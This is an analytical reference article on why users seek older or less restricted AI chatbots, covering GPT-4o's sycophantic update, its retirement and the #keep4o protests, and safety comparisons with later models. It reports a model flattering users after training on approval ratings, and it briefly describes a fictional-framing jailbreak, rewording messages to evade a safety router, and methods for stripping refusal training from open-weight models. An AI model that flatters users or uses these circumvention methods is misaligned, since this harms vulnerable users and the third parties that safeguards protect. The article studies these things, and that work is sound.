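# When users seek out less safe versions of an AI model

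## How one model comes to have safer and less safe versions

Companies that run AI chatbots keep changing them after release, often to make them less harmful. A new version may flatter people less or refuse more requests for help with a crime. Many users keep using whatever version the company offers. Others ask for the old version back, look for wordings that get past the new restrictions, move to a rival's chatbot, or download a model that someone has modified to stop it refusing requests. A change that makes one product safer can therefore lead some of its users to a less safe chatbot than the one they had, and the change's effect on overall harm depends on how many people leave and where they go.

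The best-known dispute of this kind concerned OpenAI's model GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o became the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024, and that OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### The model and the system around it

A chatbot is a model plus the system around it. The model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a reply. What it has learned is stored in a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The system is everything the company adds to turn the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software for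 processing content.

Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text and other material, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and the developer's software scores them against several "reward signals" (correctness, safety and whether users like the answer). Training then shifts the weights towards replies that score well. Changing the signals, or how much each one counts, changes how the model behaves.

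A developer can also intervene elsewhere in the system. It can write standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which the model receives with each conversation. It can add filters that block harmful messages before they reach the model or harmful replies before they reach the user. It can also use routing, which sends some messages to a different model from the one the user selected. A safety change is any change a developer makes to the model or the system that is meant to make the model's behaviour less harmful.

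In April 2025 OpenAI had to change GPT-4o's system prompt and then restore an earlier version of the model, all within two days. It had just retrained GPT-4o, partly with a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes rate a reply highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that this signal and several other adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The update finished rolling out on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and feeding their anger. Staff rewrote the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

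Although the less safe version in disputes over chatbots is often the older one, in this episode it was the newest, and the fix was to return to an earlier version.

That September, OpenAI began testing a safety router. If a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional subject, the system could pass a message to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and made message by message, and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. Routing is a system-level change that leaves GPT-4o's weights unchanged, but someone who had chosen GPT-4o could find a different model answering halfway through a painful conversation. Wu counts changes to system settings and safety mechanisms as part of managing a model, alongside replacement and retirement. This grouping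 makes sense for studying how users react, since they always encounter the model and the system together.

### Snapshots, deprecation and retirement

One name can cover many versions of a model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year without changing its name. Programmers who build products on a model usually want more stability, which providers sell them through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

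A customer using the API can request a snapshot, a fixed, dated copy of a model that the provider serves unchanged. OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *GPT-4o*, lists three snapshots of that model, including gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A shop that runs its customer-service assistant on that snapshot can expect it to answer in the same manner in June as in January. Staying on one snapshot while newer ones appear is called version pinning. A customer can instead use a moving name such as "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed that name at a newer model in August, October and November 2026.

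Wu points out that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users talked to in 2025. Programmers could reach that version until 17 February 2026 through a name that OpenAI moved from one version to the next, but the newest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024. Someone who wants "GPT-4o back" may be asking for a version that was never released as a snapshot.

Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model, usually with an end date. Retirement is when the provider stops serving the model. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that two GPT-4o snapshots will stop accepting API requests on 14 January 2027, so for now those snapshots are deprecated but still work. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced the withdrawal of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August. Requests to Anthropic's retired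 models fail.

A model can remain available on one platform after it is retired from another. GPT-4o left ChatGPT eleven months before the end date of its API snapshots. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates; Amazon's Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude models, sets its own schedule. Companies also retire models for reasons other than safety. Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones. Such a retirement may still remove a less safe version from the market, and users who liked that version will feel the loss just as they would if it had been retired for safety.

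### Jailbreaks, open weights and uncensored models

A user can sometimes get around a safeguard without switching to a different version of the model. A jailbreak is a prompt or other input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a car. The user then asks for a scene from a novel in which an experienced thief teaches an apprentice, and the chatbot supplies the method as dialogue. The model and the system haven't changed, and both still run on the company's computers, so the company can study the jailbreak and fix the weakness for all users.

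The company loses that control with an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machine. The download doesn't include the company's filters, router or standing instructions, so the only safeguards left are those trained into the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them after release. If the developer publishes a safer edition, people running the old copy can choose whether to install it.

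Some people remove the safety training from an open-weight model, producing an "uncensored" model that no longer refuses harmful requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual techniques. One retrains the model on examples with every refusal filtered out. Another finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppresses it. Both act on the weights, since a downloaded model has no outside filter to defeat. Dolphin models are a common example. A person with no training in the field can add one to a program on a home computer with a single command, through a public registry called Ollama.

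### Harm to the user and harm to others

A version of a model is called less safe here if it does worse than the current version on a measure of a specific harm, such as how often it endorses a user's false beliefs or what share of dangerous requests it answers. The same version can be less safe on one measure and safer on another.

Most of the harms at issue fall on either the user or third parties. A chatbot may harm a user by flattering them into a bad decision. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model sacrifices accuracy or the user's welfare to validate them. It may also keep chatting cheerfully after a person has hinted at suicide, or a lonely person may become dependent on it. It may harm third parties by helping a user with a fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon.

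Tests for one kind of harm can miss the other. Before the April 2025 update, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

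The trial users liked the model, which is awkward for anyone who treats user preference as a guide to user welfare. But someone may prefer a version for its warmth or its prose without noticing that flattery comes with it, so the result does not show that people want to be harmed.

The two kinds of harm also affect different people. A user who prefers a flattering chatbot is mostly harming themselves, and may be the last to notice. A fraudster who seeks out a model without refusals knows what the missing safeguard was for, and harms other people. The same measures probably won't work on both. Better explanations and more time to adjust might persuade the first user to move to a safer version, but they give the fraudster no reason to. The distinction isn't always clear, since a chatbot that feeds a user's anger at a colleague may end up harming the colleague.

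### Five responses to a safety change

After a safety change, a user can do one of five things.

1. Accept the new version. Some people adjust it to their taste. Anthropic's *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page, suggests asking the current model to review the conversations a user most appreciated and to write instructions for itself from them. This can bring back a lost tone without touching any safeguard.
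2. Work around its safeguards. Jailbreaks belong here, and so do milder tricks, such as rewording a message so that the router does not pass it on.
3. Get the old version from somewhere that still offers it, for example by paying for a snapshot through the API after the chatbot has dropped the model. People protesting at the loss of GPT-4o discussed this option, Wu found, as well as moving to other services.
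4. Switch to a substitute, which may be a rival company's chatbot or an uncensored model on the user's own computer.
5. Stop using a chatbot for that purpose. The harm ends, and so does any good the chatbot was doing.

The rest of this reference follows these five responses. A safety change works as its designers hoped on people who accept it, but the gain may shrink to nothing among people who work around it. When people leave, the result depends on what they switch to, which can be safer than the version they lost or much more dangerous. A developer can see acceptance in its own records, but it can't see much of the rest. Tse and colleagues note that once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer observe how people use it or detect patterns of abuse.

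### Why a painkiller serves as the comparison

Drug makers faced a similar problem earlier. Reformulation means replacing a drug with a version of it that is harder to abuse. Diversion means a legally supplied product goes to people or uses it was not supplied for, as when a patient sells part of a prescription to a friend. Substitution means switching to a different product when the preferred one becomes unavailable or less attractive, as when someone who can no longer get one opioid takes up another.

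In August 2010 Purdue Pharma reformulated OxyContin, a long-acting opioid painkiller. People had been crushing the original tablets to snort or inject the whole dose at once, and the new ones were much harder to crush. Users of the old tablet then had the same five choices as users of an altered chatbot. They could take the new tablet as directed, find a way to defeat it, look for leftover or foreign supplies of the old one, switch to another drug, or stop.

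The case is useful because a safer version replaced a popular product on a known date, and researchers compared survey answers, prescription records and deaths from before and after the change. A similar study of a chatbot would have to follow the same people across rival companies' services and onto private computers.

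## Who asks for the older version, and why

Most of what researchers know about people who want an old chatbot back comes from their public posts. The best-studied case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT twice.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes the complaints that filled the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Users complained of losing a tool they worked with or a personality they were fond of. In one post, which got 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was promising to bring the model back. He called the sudden withdrawal a mistake and wrote that people seemed more attached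 to particular AI models than they had been to earlier kinds of technology.

Paying users then kept access to GPT-4o for about six months. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

In the January notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It was now retiring GPT-4o because most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason, although it did consider the newer model safer in one respect. As Wu notes, it had earlier listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among GPT-5's improvements.

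OpenAI reported "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day" but did not specify which users it had counted. The protesters assumed it meant all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. On that assumption, 0.1% is about 800,000 people a day, and the share among subscribers who could select it would be much higher. If OpenAI counted only the people who opened ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be fewer people. One petition also objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would have chosen the older model if both had been equally easy to select.

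The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after the model was retired. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), counted 23,930 signatures on the main petition by 11 October 2026. Two weeks after the retirement, about thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with several hundred paper cranes. The campaigners' requests have shrunk. They first wanted the model back, then an end to the router, then the weights, and by this summer some were asking OpenAI at least to promise not to delete the model. A petition for open weights, which began in February, had 472 signatures in October, far fewer than the petition for the service.

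A coalition that made the same request in July argued that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings mostly concern danger to third parties. They don't cover flattery or emotional dependence, the harms critics of GPT-4o usually have in mind.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which 381 accounts put on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers checked every post against a list of ten codes. About 27% of the posts showed what Lai calls relational attachment, meaning that the writer treated GPT-4o as a friend, companion or source of comfort. About 13% showed dependence on the model as a tool, and 6.3% showed both. One person described GPT-4o as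 a partner in their creative business, and losing the model without notice as a heavy blow. Nearly three in five posts fitted none of the ten codes.

The two groups are not clearly separated. Lai treats one-sided emotional bonding as a form of attachment in her main text, but lists it under dependence on a tool in her codebook. The share of posts about work may therefore be lower than 13%.

Many people also objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. Lai searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for phrases about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice in any form and in 14.9% of the rest. There was no clear difference between the two groups in the language of grief and friendship. Among the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share with rights language rose to 51.6%, but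 Lai treats this jump as only suggestive. Both kinds of phrase also come from the same short posts, and someone angry enough to write "forced" may also use the word "right", whatever first caused the anger.

Everyone in Lai's sample was already posting under the protest's hashtag, so the data cannot show which users are more likely to join the protest. The protesters still later cited this result as proof that a user who loses a choice is twice as likely to join.

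Wu's later study covers a longer period and more languages. It examines 61,846 original posts on X from 6,270 accounts, made between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

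| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| Lack of an equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help with work, study or creative projects, and a shared history | 11.4% |

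Relationships are the most common reason here, as in Lai's study, though most posts that gave a reason did not mention a relationship. The protest was also about whether OpenAI had treated its customers fairly and whether GPT-5 could do what GPT-4o had done.

In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself, disclose its changes or take responsibility for them. In 42%, they asked for access to GPT-4o, and in about 20% they wanted more control over which model they used. In 21%, they wanted OpenAI to stop or undo its interventions in the model's behaviour, including the router, safety mechanisms and other restrictions. This last category is the closest in the data to a demand that a company reverse a safety change.

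Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as a rival's chatbot or paid access to an older version. Lai also found few people writing about moving elsewhere, and she suggests that many users saw GPT-4o as an individual who existed only on OpenAI's service. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But when the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to earlier research that Lai discusses.

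The 2.3% doesn't measure the share of people who left, because Wu gave each post a single main topic and someone who has settled on a rival chatbot has little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

Wu's percentages are provisional. So far one person has independently re-sorted a sample of 200 posts by reason, with moderate to good agreement, and nobody has checked the demands or topics this way. In May 2026, about three months before Wu's paper, #Keep4o Community (2026) published a campaign document analyzing 61,846 posts from the same months, apparently the same collection. Trust's rank as the leading reason looks more stable than the percentages for lower-ranked reasons. Trust also led in the campaign document, at 36%, but the share that complained about inadequate replacements was 18%, against 28% in Wu's paper.

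### Differences between languages

Attachment may be more common, or at least more visible, in some languages than in others. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, mostly on X. He searched for terms such as "4o", which match a wider range of posts than a protest slogan would. He found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

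Naito attributes the difference to culture. He argues that people in Japan tend to define themselves through their relationships and so described the change as a personal loss, while English speakers turned more often to protest, irony and jokes. The coding rules could explain some of the gap. Almost a third of the English posts, many of them memes and in-jokes, went into a catch-all category. Naito counted a joke as attachment only if it showed a lasting bond, so he would have missed a grieving person who posted a meme. Even so, a difference this large is a reason for companies not to judge the reaction to a change from English posts alone.

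### What a protest hashtag leaves out

The percentages in Lai's and Wu's studies are shares of protest posts. They can't be converted into shares of GPT-4o's users, because people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't mind the change had no reason to post #keep4o. They aren't shares of protesters either, because some accounts posted many times. Ten accounts wrote 28% of Lai's posts, and one account wrote 79 of them. Wu's accounts averaged almost ten posts each.

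Stated reasons can also be incomplete in a way that matters more for safety. Few people would write that they miss a chatbot because it agreed with everything they said, since they may have experienced the agreement as warmth. Wu's category for trust and emotional support would include both someone GPT-4o helped through a bad winter and someone whose false beliefs it encouraged, and their posts may look the same.

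### The protesters' case

The protesters deny that they are asking for something dangerous. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), published three days before the retirement, describes GPT-4o as an accessibility tool. It argues that some autistic users and people with other conditions relied on the model to organise their thoughts and prepare for dealing with other people. The movement also accuses OpenAI of selling companionship and then treating the customers who bought it as unwell. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Altman posted "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. According to the movement, he said on 29 October 2025 that there were no plans to retire the model. Eight days later, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

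These complaints about marketing and promises have some merit, even if GPT-4o turns out to be much less safe than its successors, because a company that encourages people to bond with a product takes on some responsibility for how the bond ends.

By May 2026, the campaign's preferred solution was for OpenAI to offer subscribers GPT-4o as a paid add-on, with a daily limit on use to control the company's costs. OpenAI would freeze the model as it was. The campaigners see the freeze as an advantage because people would be paying for the model they know, but it would also preserve any faults the model has.

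The movement relies heavily on its own survey for evidence. Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, analysed 645 responses from December 2025, when subscribers could still use GPT-4o. They advertised the survey under #keep4o and on the Reddit forum r/chatgptcomplaints, and they disclose that they both belong to the movement. Among GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Although the movement rarely posted about alternatives, nine in ten of the current users in this group had looked for one, and about 95% of those who looked had found nothing adequate.

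Respondents also rated how well their lives were going on a ten-point scale. Current users with conditions recalled a gain of about four points while they had stable access to GPT-4o and an equally large drop after August 2025. The survey results don't support the movement's comparison of this effect to that of antidepressants. The comparison rests on a number that measures how closely people's reported improvement tracked their reported reliance on the model, whereas a drug trial compares people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. The survey had no comparison group, and respondents were recalling their past wellbeing in the middle of a campaign to save the model.

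Several hundred people in the survey said GPT-4o helped them in ways that OpenAI's figure for daily use can't measure. We can't tell from the survey how common such people are.

Among the survey's respondents who had already left ChatGPT, 97% gave the router as a reason, and 80% called it the main one. They left while GPT-4o was still available, so by their own account a safety measure mattered more than the loss of the model. The survey recruited on a complaints forum, so these percentages would surely be lower among former users in general.

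### Attachment as a safety concern

Critics reply that the attachment is part of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its withdrawal. The study interprets #keep4o as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable. Naito argues that once many people have bonded with a model, any later safety change becomes commercially and politically difficult, so a company has a limited period to correct the model easily. OpenAI's retreat in August 2025, days after the launch, fits this account.

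Some of the attachments may also have done harm. In the week of the first protest, Platformer summarised a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The reporters found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who appeared to believe them. Families began suing OpenAI that month, and according to 量子位, seven more lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and the conversations that people choose to post online are not typical.

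Opposition to a product's withdrawal is weak evidence that the product was harmful, since people also campaign to save libraries and bus routes. People can also mourn a model that was not at the centre of a scandal over flattery. Five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3, and one of them gave a eulogy about how much the Sonnet version had shaped them.

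The protests also don't show that GPT-4o was good for people, because users would presumably defend a model that cultivated dependence just as warmly. Only evidence about how the model behaved and what happened to its users can show whether it was good for them or made them dependent. Naito's point about how hard it is for a company to change a much-loved model holds whether or not the attachment is healthy.

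### People who want a model that doesn't refuse

People who run AI models on their own computers have different complaints. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for users of open-weight models. They used software to group posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the busiest relevant discussions.

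Many of the forum's members had practical reasons for leaving commercial services. One complained that unannounced updates had broken a working system. Another used language models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. A third had calculated that processing a large batch of text at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. An open-weight model that still refuses dangerous requests could meet these needs.

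Other members wanted the refusals gone. Some wrote horror stories, and some used the models for erotic role-play, which they defended as an outlet and a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Others objected on principle to a company deciding what an adult may ask, and one compared a model with safety filters to a knife too dull to cut. Lee and colleagues point out that anyone can undo the safety training, which these users value and safety researchers worry about. Members mostly thought the risk of misuse was low, or at least that restricting models would not reduce it, because bad actors will exist whatever models are available.

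The study describes motives without counting them, so it doesn't show how many members want uncensored models or what proportion of those write fiction. Its subjects are also unusual, because the difficult installation and weaker performance they complained about probably put off many people who would otherwise have joined them. The discussions end before the GPT-4o dispute began, and they show an ongoing dislike of safeguards rather than a reaction to one particular change.

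### Three things people may be asking for

A user who asks for the old model, or for a less restricted one, can mean at least three things. These call for different responses from the developer, although users may phrase them all the same way.

Some people want a quality that happens to come with weaker safety. Most of the reasons in Wu's table are of this sort or are about fairness. Someone who misses GPT-4o's humour, or the way it helped with a story, is not asking for flattery, and a developer can try to supply the humour without it. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the movement found GPT-5.1 colder and more "managed". Even a warm and safe new model may not replace the one people miss. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports an OpenAI developer's explanation that a model's personality shifts by chance with every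 training run, so the company could not recreate GPT-4o's character even if it tried.

Some users may value the older model for the same trait that makes it less safe. A person who feels accepted because the chatbot never disagrees will feel a loss when the new model honestly disagrees, however kindly it does so.

Other people want permission to do something lawful that the newer model refuses or handles badly. They include the horror writers on r/LocalLLaMA and some of the GPT-4o protesters. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 71% of current users reported that the router had intervened during creative writing, and 92% that it had done so when they talked about personal experiences or feelings. The developer can respond to these users by refusing less and aiming its safeguards more precisely. OpenAI accepted part of this complaint in its retirement notice. It promised to address unnecessary refusals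 and preachy replies, and said it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. People who want permission can also be attached to the model. When the companion app Replika scaled back erotic role-play in 2023, users lost a lawful pastime, but the research Lai reviews found that many reacted as though their companion had died.

A third group wants help with causing harm, and these studies hardly cover it. Wu's scheme has no category for it, and members of r/LocalLLaMA described bad actors as people other than themselves. Public posts are a poor source of evidence about this group, since a fraudster gains nothing by announcing why refusals are a problem for him. Records of what people type into these systems, or of what investigators find after a crime, would be more informative.

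No responsible developer will try to satisfy this last group, but its requests make it harder to serve everyone else. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about poison, and a model with no refusals will answer both. But if a developer makes refusals too broad, the novelist may switch to a model that has none. Requests for warmth are easier to accommodate in this respect, because a developer can try to make a chatbot friendlier without loosening its rules on poison.

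## How much less safe the preferred version is

OpenAI said it withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. It acknowledged that the update also urged people into impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions, and that this raised concerns about users' mental health.

### What the tests missed in April 2025

In the update that added the reward signal based on users' ratings, OpenAI also wanted ChatGPT to make better use of fresher data and of its memory, meaning what it retains about a person from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI later reported that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

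OpenAI staff recognised the problem only after release, from early usage and users' comments. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone. Other staff were researching emotional reliance, but pre-launch checks did not yet include their work. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply, and a user may approve of many flattering replies before the flattery does any damage.

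The episode doesn't show how safe GPT-4o was the rest of the time. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, and by August the protesters had been using GPT-4o without that update for months. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced" but gave no measurement. To judge the model people wanted back, we have to compare it with its replacements.

### OpenAI's comparisons with later models

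When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat. These figures depend heavily on which questions the testers ask, so they don't show how often everyday replies were sycophantic.

In the most direct comparison of the two models on mental health, psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those where the user showed signs of relying on the chatbot emotionally.

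OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 50 undesired replies per 100 to 24, or from 10 to about 5. OpenAI had also chosen conversations likely to produce bad replies, so even the underlying rates would be a poor guide to ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had guessed at random.

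OpenAI had an interest in making its new model look good. But it also had a reason not to publish evidence that GPT-4o was worse than its successor, because Adam Raine's parents had already sued it over GPT-4o. The finding that GPT-4o was less safe is therefore easier to believe than the exact size of the difference.

The clinicians rated a GPT-5 update from 3 October, and the August version was much weaker on the same subjects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October update with a version from 15 August, using AI models as judges. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in mental health conversations and from 50.7% to 97.6% in those about emotional reliance. The people who demanded GPT-4o back in August were therefore rejecting a replacement that still failed most of the hard mental health tests. OpenAI said that the GPT-5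 it launched that month had improved on flattery, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, but GPT-4o was not in this test, so the scores don't show how far ahead of GPT-4o it was.

Two weeks later OpenAI published more scores, including some for GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational version. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Higher scores are safer.

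| Type of difficult conversation | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Intention to self-harm | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

Some scores for the same dated versions changed between the two rounds. On emotional reliance, the August version went from 50.7% to 68.8%. On replies to people who intended to harm themselves, the October update raised the score from 87.4% to 93.3% in the first round, but the second round showed no improvement. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, though the jump on delusions and psychosis is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

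The way OpenAI built the tests also favours newer models. It chose cases that its existing models handled poorly, and the test conversations typically already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the tests make those older models look worse than they usually are.

GPT-5.1 Instant, one of the models OpenAI gave more personality after the protests, did slightly worse than the October version on delusions and emotional reliance, though the added personality may not be the cause. Early measurements from live conversations also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, with low statistical confidence, but a slight improvement on mental health. The same model resisted known jailbreaks better than its predecessor, scoring 97.6% against 85.0%. A newer version can therefore be harder to misuse while being a little less safe for people who rely on it.

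Later scores for self-harm conversations are higher. OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.1, 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 98.7% for GPT-5.4, all for the "Thinking" versions, which reason for longer before they answer.

### An outside test of empathy and safety

*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a study from outside OpenAI, found that the newer models were better in one respect and worse in another. Michael and Anastasia Keeman tested the protesters' claim that OpenAI's models had lost their empathy by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, an intermediate reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a small member of the GPT-5 family.

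A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, each ten messages long. Eight were about mental health and six about companionship. Each model went through every conversation five times, with the same short instruction to be warm, helpful and honest about its limits. An AI judge then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the average scores for three of the qualities and for an overall score that weights all six.

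| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the overall score were small enough to be chance, but the differences in crisis recognition and advice were not. GPT-4o fell 1.59 points short of a perfect score for recognising a crisis, and GPT-5-mini fell 0.80 short. For advice, GPT-4o fell 0.30 short and GPT-5-mini fell 0.72 short. When a user asked whether to stop taking a medicine, GPT-4o consistently suggested talking to a doctor, while the newer models were more willing to discuss the question themselves. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

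These averages hide some very poor replies. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for recognising the crisis over the whole conversation, but only 3.6 at the second and third messages, when the teenager was first describing the problem. In two of the five runs, it failed to recognise the crisis during those messages. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. All the models tended to score well in the last few messages, as the scripted problems were easing, which raised the averages.

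GPT-4o could also start well and then miss a danger that grew slowly. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, its score for recognising a crisis fell from 10 at the first message to 4 at the eighth. GPT-5-mini still scored 9.87 at that point.

These results have several limitations. The AI judge runs on EmpathyC, a commercial platform owned by Michael Keeman's company, and the Keemans had not yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. Earlier research found that apologetic wording alone can change which reply an AI judge rates as safer. With only five runs of each conversation, one or two odd replies can change an average a lot. The scripted user also sends the same next message whatever the model says, whereas a real person might calm down or get worse.

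The tested models also differed from what ChatGPT users had. GPT-5-mini may not behave like the full GPT-5. The Keemans used all three models through the API, so the test left out ChatGPT's memory and router. The GPT-4o they tested may have differed from the one in ChatGPT in 2025, which never had a fixed snapshot.

The protesters may have noticed a real change despite the finding on empathy. The judge scored how well a reply recognised and reflected a person's feelings, but gave no separate score for humour, prose style or flattery, any of which a user might call warmth. All three models also averaged almost nine out of ten, which left little room for a difference to appear.

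Few outside tests compare the two generations on safety. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of AI, had 490 paid evaluators take part in 850 conversations without knowing which model was which. They slightly preferred GPT-4o, but the test measured preference rather than safety. The Keemans and OpenAI's clinicians used different methods, and both found that GPT-4o handled self-harm worse than the newer model they tested. Only the Keemans' study found that GPT-4o gave safer advice.

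### What the lawsuits allege

Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI that August, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). They allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

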